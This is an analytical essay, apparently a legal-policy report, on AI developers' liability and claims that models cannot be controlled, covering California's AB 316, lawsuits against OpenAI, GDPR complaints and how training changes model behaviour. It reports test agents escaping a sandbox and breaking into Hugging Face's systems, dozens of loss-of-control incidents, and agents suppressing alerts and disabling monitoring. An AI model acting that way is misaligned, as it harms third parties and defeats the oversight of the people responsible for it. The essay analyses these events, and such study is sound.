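Both answers depend on nobody at the company having chosen to cancel the appointments. The second also makes a claim about what the company did beforehand, which the clinic can investigate. The clinic could ask whether the trials used computer systems like a real clinic's. It could also point out that, at the usual 95% confidence level, 200,000 trials without a failure do not rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 67,000. At that rate, an agent given a million such tasks a day would fail about 15 times a day.

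A third possible answer, harder to classify, is that the agent's behaviour was so extraordinary that it broke the chain of causation between the company's work and the loss. Defendants often make this argument about a third party's crime. Here the only third party is the agent, so the argument looks like a legal rewording of the forbidden defence that the AI is to blame. But the developer would support it with "evidence relevant to causation", which the law allows. A judge could reasonably let the company show that the behaviour was unforeseeable but not let it tell the jury that the agent was to blame.

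Developers can therefore still use most of the uncontrollability claim under AB 316. A developer can argue that nobody could have expected this kind of output, that no available training would have prevented it, or that the plaintiff cannot show what went wrong inside the model. It can blame a user who steered the model, as OpenAI did in the *Raine* case. It can probably also argue that nobody at the company had the state of mind that actual malice requires, because AB 316 concerns who caused the harm and does not mention intent. The committee's staff asked how claims that require intent should work when an AI causes the harm, but did not answer the question.

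The California law stops developers from arguing that no human is responsible because no human chose what the AI did. That argument was never very persuasive, and the law's main benefit may be that it makes companies talk about their testing and precautions. This benefit is limited to cases under California law. A Texas AI law that came into force on the same day takes a different approach and, according to Baker Botts, emphasises intentional misconduct.

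### The Hugging Face break-in

The committee's staff expected the law to matter most when an AI did something that nobody wanted and nobody could trace to a human design choice. A possible example came within seven months, in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

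A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. Its position, quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST accuses the company of violating a California computer crime law that forbids knowingly accessing someone's computer system, or causing access to it, without permission. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from replying that the agents did the hacking. LASST is asking for a court order against further break-ins and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

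AB 316 may not help LASST much. The ban applies when an AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not sued. LASST says it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of doing other work. OpenAI can argue that LASST chose to spend its time this way.

The computer crime law also requires knowledge. Even if OpenAI cannot blame its agents, LASST must still prove that someone at the company knew what the agents were doing. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok". If OpenAI did find out from Hugging Face, that allegation will be difficult to prove, at least for the attack itself.

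### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices. The other concerns public nuisance, which roughly means conduct that endangers or seriously interferes with the public as a whole.

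Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately, but a court order about testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

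The state's lawyers say the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. They dismiss the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction. They allege that the company deliberately removes some safeguards for such tests, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out.

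Removing safeguards can be reasonable, because a developer may have to test a model without the filters that customers get to find out what it can do. But the developer then depends more on the test environment to contain the model. OpenAI could have made ordinary engineering checks of whether the test computer could reach the internet and whether anyone was watching it, even with no idea what its agents would try.

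The state also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with the claim that the attack was foreseeable. A zookeeper should expect trouble if a tiger's gate is open, because he cannot predict what the tiger will do. OpenAI might not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but the state needs only to show that the company should have expected its agents to break into something.

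OpenAI's public statements make this easier. The state says the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it will use those warnings to show that OpenAI knew about the risk, as Walters did with ChatGPT's disclaimers. The deception part of the case is an even bigger problem for the claim that the agents were uncontrollable. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests took place under strict control and constant oversight, so saying now that nobody could have controlled the agents would support the allegation that those assurances were misleading.

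Boone reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem every major lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

The point about other labs could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, much as its expert in *Walters* said that every major model could produce false information. But it weakens any claim that the attack was unforeseeable, because if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI knew about it too. A shared problem also doesn't show that OpenAI or its competitors took the available precautions.

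### More than 80 incidents

The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Repeated incidents weaken a claim that an escape was unforeseeable. A company might blame one escape on a rare combination of circumstances, but after dozens it should expect another. The number 80 is hard to interpret, however, until OpenAI or the state says when the incidents happened and what they involved.

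The dates matter because an escape in August could not have warned OpenAI in July. The state says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since the one on Hugging Face. Some of these may have happened after it, and others may have happened before it without anyone at OpenAI noticing. Unnoticed attacks gave the company no warning either, although a judge might ask why nobody was monitoring for them.

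The incidents may also differ greatly in seriousness. "Lost control" could describe an agent that opened a file without permission as well as one that attacked another company. Ten earlier attempts to reach the internet would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected the July attack, much stronger than 80 minor breaches of instructions. The number of tests also matters, but less, because even a rare attack on another company is serious enough to guard against.

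OpenAI has most of this information. The state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the case continues, the state can ask the judge to order the company to hand over more.

The dates matter less for the court order Bonta wants, because an order would govern what OpenAI does next. The company now knows that its agents can escape, whatever it knew in July. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A judge can consider all of this when deciding whether the danger is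 continuing. If OpenAI replied that it cannot reliably control its agents, that would give the judge a reason to restrict the tests.

### Does AB 316 apply to a lawsuit by the state?

The committee's staff wrote in 2025 that the ban "applies to any civil action", which would include a lawsuit by the attorney general. The law's text is less clear because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The plaintiff here is the People of the State of California, but the agents broke into a private company's systems.

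The public nuisance claim fits the law's text better than the unfair competition claim does. The state says that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on internet-connected computers, so the people of California are arguably the victims as well as the plaintiff. OpenAI could answer that endangering people is not the same as harming them. The allegation that OpenAI misled the public fits poorly, because people at the company made the promises about safety, not its agents.

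The state does not list AB 316 among the laws it is suing under, but AB 316 could still apply, because it limits what a defendant can argue and does not create a right to sue. A judge would not have to decide whether it applies unless OpenAI tried to blame its agents. That defence would be weak, because Bonta accuses the company of running dangerous tests in a flawed environment and of misleading people about them, and OpenAI could not rebut either accusation by pointing to the agents' autonomy.

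AB 316 would be more useful to Hugging Face if the company sued OpenAI in California for the damage to its own systems. Hugging Face would clearly be "the plaintiff", and OpenAI could not argue that the agents had caused the damage on their own. OpenAI could still dispute whether anyone should have foreseen the attack, so the two sides would argue about the earlier escapes and who knew about them.

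## What companies have told legislators and regulators

AI companies seldom tell legislators that their models are too random to control. In comments on proposed laws, they and their investors more often say that somebody else controls how people use a model, or that liability would hold back American companies while Chinese ones catch up. These arguments could protect developers as much as claiming they cannot control their models would, but evidence that a developer can change its model's behaviour would not refute them. The closest example of a developer claiming it lacks control comes from Europe, where OpenAI said it could not correct the date of birth ChatGPT gave for a man.

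### Swearing to an uncertain risk

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety precautions before release and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. The governor vetoed it that September. Google had opposed laws of this kind, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, had also opposed them.

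The bill required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms their models might reasonably cause and how far their precautions might fall short. In a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, a16z (2024) argued that such statements were inherently imprecise, and that an officer who left out a dire but unlikely consequence might face criminal charges. It added that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety.

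The point about measures was fair, but the fear of prosecution was exaggerated. a16z acknowledged in the same letter that perjury in California requires wilfulness, including knowledge of the relevant facts. An officer who honestly wrote that the risk was about 1 in 10,000, and possibly ten times higher, would not have committed perjury even if the harm then happened. A developer can also reduce a risk without being sure how large it is.

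a16z objected to the penalties too. The attorney general could seek 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, which is $10 million and then $30 million if the computing cost $100 million. A court could also order the developer to shut down or delete the model. The firm urged Wiener to think again, partly because existing law already made it a crime to create bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks.

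Those criminal laws apply mainly to the attacker, though. Elsewhere in the letter, a16z said that developers' liability under existing tort law was limited because their contracts with users often rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That reasoning would not apply to a stranger killed in an attack, who would have no contract with the developer and whose death would not be a purely economic loss.

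### Comments on the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. Google and OpenAI both replied on 13 March. They both asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones, but only Google made an argument about control.

In its comment, Google (2025) proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be liable for that step. Google said a developer often has "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses its model. It wanted developers to document the model for deployers, and deployers to manage the risks and monitor what happens.

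This claim about other companies' conduct is often right. If a debt collector builds a chatbot on Google's model and tells it to threaten people, the debt collector wrote the instructions and can read the conversations. But Google's rule would also make Google liable for dangerous tendencies that come from training, because the developer has the most control over training.

Google then made an exception that does not follow from its rule: "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." A criminal who misuses a model has the most control over the crime but no wish to prevent it. If the developer could easily have blocked the misuse, a rule based on control gives no obvious reason to excuse the developer. Google's argument about deployers also does not help it when it both trains and deploys the model, as it does with Gemini. In the *Gavalas* case, there was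 no other company between Google and the user.

Changes made by others are a bigger problem with open models because anyone can download and alter their weights, the numbers set in training. In a comment on these models, Google (2024) told a federal agency that "upstream developers cannot verify the end uses" of what they release. The developer cannot monitor a copy or take it back once someone has downloaded it. However, the developer did decide to release the weights, and Google said in the same comment that developers should address safety before deployment and set a high bar for testing.

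OpenAI did not tell the White House that anything was beyond its control. In its comment, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, complained of 781 AI bills in the states and warned that China could overtake the United States. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with the federal government on testing and national security. In return, they would get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations" on frontier model security, such as SB 1047. (Preemption means that federal law overrides state law.)

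Lehane said in an interview quoted in Insurance Journal (2025) that companies could receive the protections if they voluntarily worked with the US AI Safety Institute to review their models. The word "including" leaves it unclear whether OpenAI wanted only to escape laws like SB 1047 or also to limit ordinary lawsuits by injured people. The proposal did not tie protection to a model's test results, so a company might qualify just by taking part. The figure of 781 bills adds little, because state AI bills cover everything from deepfakes to bias, and many do not concern this kind of liability.

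a16z told the White House to regulate harmful uses of AI and not the development of models. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, argued that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law does forbid using one to hurt people. That comparison leaves out product liability. A manufacturer whose laptop battery catches fire can be liable for how it built the laptop, even if the owner did nothing wrong.

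They also wrote that "using AI is not a defense", and a16z later wrote in its roadmap for federal legislation that it does not want AI to be a "liability shield". These statements sound like California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI. But a16z mainly meant people who use AI to break the law, whereas AB 316 also covers the companies that develop it.

According to Tech Policy Press, Google's governance plan says that common AI systems such as chatbots generally need no new regulatory regime, because governments can apply or update existing laws when specific harms appear. The commentary objects that most existing laws depend on identifying a specific act and a responsible institution, while harm from AI may be spread across several companies. Dividing liability by steps, as Google proposed in 2025, might make this worse, since each company could tell the victim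 that the failure happened at another company's step.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

A developer can argue that it could not have prevented a harm, or that somebody else could have prevented it more cheaply. These arguments are different, because a developer might have full control over a failure and still not be the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Economists call that party the least-cost avoider, and liability rules often try to put the loss on it.

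Working out who could prevent a harmful output at the lowest cost can be harder than it looks. Suppose 500 companies build products on one model, and each could add a $1,000 filter that blocks a certain dangerous answer. The developer could stop that answer in all their products with $100,000 of extra training. Each filter costs less than the training, but together the filters cost $500,000. The companies may also not realise they need a filter. If each sees the answer twice a year, it may take it for a fluke, while a developer that collected their reports would have 1,000 examples a year.

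a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* discusses this principle with unusual candour for an investor in AI companies. It accepts that users cannot rewrite a model's weights and that developers and deployers are better placed than users to make a product safer by changing its design. a16z's objection is to the cost. To reduce the risk almost to zero, it says, a company might have to refuse whole categories of questions, make its answers more generic or restrict users to structured prompts, and the product would be far less valuable.

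a16z assumes that developers could reduce the risk by making the product much less useful, so it is not claiming that they cannot control outputs. Its example, a choice between a useless product and a dangerous one, is extreme. A developer might cut dangerous answers by 90% while refusing only a few more harmless questions. a16z itself recommends the usual test for design defects, under which a developer must adopt a safer design only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That test would already protect a developer from having to make its chatbot useless.

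The firm wants much more protection than that:

- Courts would presume that the user is liable for outputs the user prompted, unless responsibility clearly lay with the developer.
- Legislators would consider capping damages and setting a deadline for claims that runs from the product's release.
- Each defendant would pay only its own share of the damages.
- Developers would have ways to get weak claims dismissed quickly.

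Nearly everything a chatbot writes is a response to a prompt, so the presumption could apply very widely. It is reasonable for a fraudster who asks for a convincing phishing email, but not for Riehl, the journalist in *Walters*, who asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and got a false accusation against a friend. a16z says it means people who use AI to break the law or generate unlawful content, and it accepts that children and mental health may need special rules. But its example of a developer that should be liable is one that intentionally designs a product to do wrong, so the exception would not cover a careless developer unless courts read it broadly.

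Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) says the presumption would let developers win many cases on a motion to dismiss. At that stage the plaintiff has usually not seen the developer's internal tests, which are the best evidence of how often the model fails and whether the developer could have fixed the problem. The presumption would therefore help developers most in cases where only they have that evidence.

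Making each defendant pay only its share of the damages has a large effect when the main wrongdoer has no money. If a jury awards $10 million and finds a penniless user 90% at fault and the developer 10%, the developer pays $1 million and the victim loses the rest. Under joint and several liability, the alternative rule, the developer could have to pay all $10 million. a16z is right that this can be harsh on a start-up that did little wrong, but under its proposal the victim, who did nothing wrong, bears the $9 million loss instead.

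### A shield in Illinois and proposals for more liability

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", which include mass-casualty events. One condition is that the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land reports that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026 and that it was before a state Senate committee in April.

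OpenAI supported the bill. It told Wired, in a comment that Fortune (2026) quotes, that it did so because this approach reduces the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people have the technology. This is an argument about good policy that a company with complete control over its models could also make.

The bill would remove liability for ordinary carelessness in the most damaging cases. A developer that negligently skipped a cheap test would have the same protection as one that had taken every possible precaution, provided it met the bill's other conditions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get "near total protection" in return for very little.

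Another critic told the magazine that it would be very hard to prove that a company acted intentionally with AI. This is true, but the bill also excludes recklessness, which generally means ignoring a known serious risk. A plaintiff might prove recklessness with internal warnings or a record of earlier incidents, much as California hopes to use OpenAI's earlier losses of control over its agents. Recklessness could be harder to prove against a developer that never looked for the danger than against one that found it and released the model anyway.

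In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937). Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) says the bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers. This would address OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University cases that ChatGPT is not a product. It would not necessarily resolve the claim that developers cannot control outputs, because they could still argue that no safer design was available.

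Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to fight cyberattacks by rogue agents. But a rogue agent may do something nobody wanted, whereas misuse involves a wrongdoer who can be prosecuted. Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, so saying that nobody expected the agent's behaviour could protect a developer better against a criminal charge than against a claim for damages.

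The European Commission proposed a more modest change in 2022, the AI Liability Directive. Claimants would still have had to show that the defendant was at fault, for instance by breaching a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and the output had caused the damage, a court could have presumed the link between fault and output unless the defendant disproved it. This would have helped claimants who could show carelessness but could not see inside the model, though it would not have made a careful developer liable for a random error. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement, which left the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as the main change in this area.

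### False personal data in Europe

People can also complain about a false statement under Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires organisations that decide how to use personal data to keep it accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have errors about them corrected. They do not have to prove that anyone believed the false statement or that it cost them money, two points on which Walters lost in Georgia.

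In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure instead of indicating that it lacked the information. The group's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date on the grounds that correction was not possible. The company could block information in response to certain prompts, such as his name, but only by blocking everything about him. Its general position was that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research".

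OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from discussing Schrems, but said it lacked the finer control over its output needed to correct one fact. Blocking everything about a well-known campaigner would deprive users of information they have good reason to want, so OpenAI's reply has some merit. It is less clear why OpenAI could not have used a second program to remove any date of birth from answers about Schrems.

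noyb also treated the problem as structural, citing a New York Times report that chatbots invented information between 3% and 27% of the time. Those figures are old, and they do not support noyb's point as well as it thought. They suggest that invention was common, but a ninefold difference between chatbots also suggests that the rate depended heavily on how companies had built them.

The group's second complaint concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was and got the false answer that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer did give his home town and the number of his sons correctly. In the complaint, dated 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) quotes OpenAI's terms of use, in which the company attributes errors about real people to probability, as its lawyers had in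 *Walters*. The group reads this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the duty of accuracy.

That reading is too strong, because OpenAI said only that some answers might be wrong, and Article 5 calls for reasonable steps to fix errors. noyb itself also assumed in its requests that OpenAI has more control than its terms suggest. It asked Norway's data protection authority to fine the company and order it to delete the false output and fine-tune its model (train it further) until its answers about Holmen were accurate.

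The error then went away without such an order. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that ChatGPT stopped telling the story after an update, and that noyb attributed this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web for people. OpenAI blamed probability in its terms, but web search seems to have helped, and it did not require changing how the model samples words. noyb and Holmen still worry that the false information remains inside the model. Even if it does, OpenAI could have blocked questions about Holmen with little effect on anyone else, because he was not a public figure.

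A task force of European data protection authorities took a mixed view of OpenAI's position. Mondaq reports that the task force accepted that the purpose of ChatGPT's data processing was to train the model and not to provide accurate information. This helps OpenAI, because whether data counts as inaccurate under the GDPR depends partly on why an organisation uses it. But it is a strange description of what happens when someone asks ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen is, because that person wants an answer.

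The task force also wanted companies to tell users plainly that the text might be "biased or made up". Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* says the task force noted that OpenAI suggests that people have their data erased when correction "is not feasible due to the technical complexity of ChatGPT". The GDPR is tougher than negligence law on the burden of proof. Mondaq says that OpenAI must show that its chosen measures work, whereas Walters had to show that OpenAI's fell short.

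Regulators have spent most of their time deciding who should handle the complaints. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement, then decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. The complaint went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and was still pending in late 2025. In the Holmen complaint, noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handled sales and that the real decisions were made in the United States, but according to noyb's log, the Irish authority took the lead in that case too. It was still open in November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it.

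Italy acted faster. In November 2024 its data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations connected with ChatGPT. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe, although authorities in Spain, France and Poland, among others, had opened investigations. The Court of Rome annulled the order in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. OpenAI therefore did not have to persuade the court that accuracy was technically unachievable.

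### What the same companies say they can control

Some of these companies and investors have also described how much developers can predict or control:

| Who | Outside the developer's control | Within its control, or predictable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Terms of use, which noyb quoted on 20 March 2025: errors about real people come from the probabilistic nature of machine learning | Comment to the White House, 13 March 2025: the laws that predict gains in AI capability are "incredibly precise" (Lehane) |
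| Google | Comment to the White House, 13 March 2025: developers often cannot see or control what deployers do (Google) | Comment on open models, 2024: developers should address safety before deployment and test to a high standard (Google) |
| a16z | Letter on SB 1047, 2 August 2024: statements about a model's risks are inherently imprecise (a16z) | Undated guide to liability: companies control the design of their systems, and users do not (a16z) |

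None of these pairs of statements is a direct contradiction. Google's two statements concern different stages, and a16z could argue that a company can control its design without knowing every result. OpenAI was describing scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model will improve as the developer spends more on computing. They predict overall performance, not how often ChatGPT will produce an accusation of murder.

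Another passage in OpenAI's comment is harder to reconcile with blaming probability. OpenAI said that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more likely to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud or intellectual property theft. It attributed this to the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American intellectual property, though a simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into training its models to refuse. Either way, OpenAI was treating the models' behaviour as the result of choices by the people behind them, even though DeepSeek's models sample their words at random just as ChatGPT does.

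## How far training changes what a model tends to say

Developers can change how often their models give a certain kind of answer, as OpenAI assumed in its remarks about DeepSeek. The changes can be large. Between August and October 2025, OpenAI cut the share of unsafe replies in one difficult mental health test from 73% to 7%. Developers have also made their models worse by accident. They can estimate many failure rates before release. Most of this evidence comes from the developers themselves, and nearly all of it concerns kinds of output, such as flattery or invented facts, rather than particular sentences.

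### How each method moves probability

The three tokens in the earlier example have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the softmax formula gives the third token a probability of 9.0%. If training lowers that token's score by 3 and the sampling program stays the same, its probability falls to 0.5%, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 72.7% and 26.8%. In a million draws, the third token would appear about 4,900 times instead of 90,000.

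Developers can start with the training data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Each example raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the rest, so leaving out a kind of text removes examples that would make the model more likely to produce it. That should work better for bomb-making instructions than for false statements. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text doesn't label which statements are true, and that arbitrary facts, such as a pet's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) partly credits the composition of the pretraining data for the better behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, released that September, but doesn't give a figure for how much it helped.

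Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People or existing models write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers. How much each token's score changes depends on the token's current probability. If the good answer uses the first of the three tokens, that token's score rises in proportion to 1 − 0.665, or 0.335, while the second and third scores fall in proportion to 0.245 and 0.090. At a step size of 1, one update would cut the third token's probability from 9.0% to 6.8%.

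OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains models with reinforcement learning. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings use several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

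Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the model they started with, because training can otherwise push a model into strange outputs that happen to earn high rewards. A common version of the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response and r(x, y) is its reward. E is the average over responses from π, the model in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's output distribution has moved from that of π₀, the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over π's responses, and it is zero when the two distributions match. β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence relative to the reward.

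The distribution that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In the ideal case, training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the three tokens are three complete answers, and the developer gives the third a reward of −3 and the others zero. With β at 1, this is equivalent to lowering the third score by 3, and the answer's probability falls from 9.0% to 0.5%. With β at 3, a heavier penalty for drift, it falls only to 3.5%. Real training only approximates this result, but the developer chooses both the rewards and the penalty.

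Both kinds of post-training do little to reduce failures that are already rare. If a model makes a false accusation once in 10,000 answers, a developer that samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing none, and it can't penalise a failure it hasn't seen. Developers therefore look for prompts on which the model fails often, and train and test on those.

Two other methods do not change the model. A system prompt is written instructions that the software places before the user's message. Because it changes the input, it can change every score that follows, and a company can rewrite it in minutes. An output filter is a separate program that checks an answer and can block it before the user sees it. A filter that catches 90% of the 100 false accusations in a million answers lets ten through. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the other answers, users lose about 10,000 good ones.

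### Teaching a model to leave a question blank

OpenAI's best-known figures on hallucination compare two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost always guesses, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini often declines to answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

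The newer model made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, and its share of right answers was only two percentage points lower. When it did answer, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini, so its blanks mostly replaced mistakes. It left half the questions unanswered, which many users would dislike in a quiz, but this would have suited Riehl, who needed ChatGPT to keep refusing to summarise a document it couldn't open.

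This comparison was between two products, not between two ways of training one model, so some of the 49-point drop in errors may have come from other differences between them. There is still good reason to think the rewards matter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, argues that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, guessing can only help, even when the question is a stranger's birthday and the chance of being right is 1 in 365. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. If it loses three points, the guess has to be more than 75% likely to be right.

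OpenAI says in its article that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Its expert's evidence in *Walters* can still be true, since a model can be confident and wrong, but the article makes it harder for OpenAI to present invented facts as unavoidable.

OpenAI also had an interest in how it presented these findings. The figures favour its newer product, and the article puts much of the blame on public scoreboards that count only right answers, which spreads responsibility across the industry. A developer still decides how to grade its own model during training, even if it can't change other people's scoreboards.

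A year later, OpenAI reported further progress in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model. It tested Astra on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error, checking whether the model made any error in reply and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports a fall from 12.2% to 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, but that test appears to cover false claims about what the model can do, so the result is weak evidence about invented crimes.

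The test on reported errors is directly relevant to cases like *Starbuck* because it is a routine way to check whether a model still makes a particular false statement after someone has complained about it. Of the hallucination measurements here, it comes closest to measuring control over a single output. But the improvement is an average over many complaints, so it does not guarantee that the model stopped making the false statement in any particular complaint.

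### Replies to people in crisis

The evidence is stronger for conversations about mental health, because OpenAI compared two versions of the same default model seven weeks apart. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that its policies allowed. Subtracting from 100% gives the failures:

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 72.7% | 7.4% |
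| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians helped OpenAI, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' replies. OpenAI then did further post-training and changed the product, for example by sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

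The first two rows probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to do poorly, and almost any new version would have looked better. The company also used the same written guides to teach the model and to judge it, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to meet the grading criteria.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports smaller reductions. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found that the newer model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, the model at issue in the coordinated California lawsuits. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI estimated that failures in real conversations fell by about 65% for mental health and self-harm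 and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

Estimates from real conversations matter most for liability because they concern replies people actually received, but they are also the hardest to check. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It warned that when a problem is this rare, small changes in how it counts cases can shift the result considerably. I trust the direction of the change more than the 65% figure.

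OpenAI published these figures a month before it answered the Raines' lawsuit, when it had an interest in showing that it had dealt with the problem. But a large improvement can also count against a defendant, because it suggests that many of the earlier replies were avoidable. It does not prove that OpenAI could have achieved the same result by April 2025, when Adam Raine died, but the company was already training its models on human feedback by then, as its expert had told the court in *Walters*.

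The reductions are measured across a category of output, so they can't establish whether the new version would have changed one particular reply. But if an update prevents 65% of bad replies, and a user received ten independent ones, the chance that it would have prevented none of the ten is about 1 in 36,000. Even though real replies aren't independent, a long record of failures makes it much easier to argue that better training would have prevented at least one.

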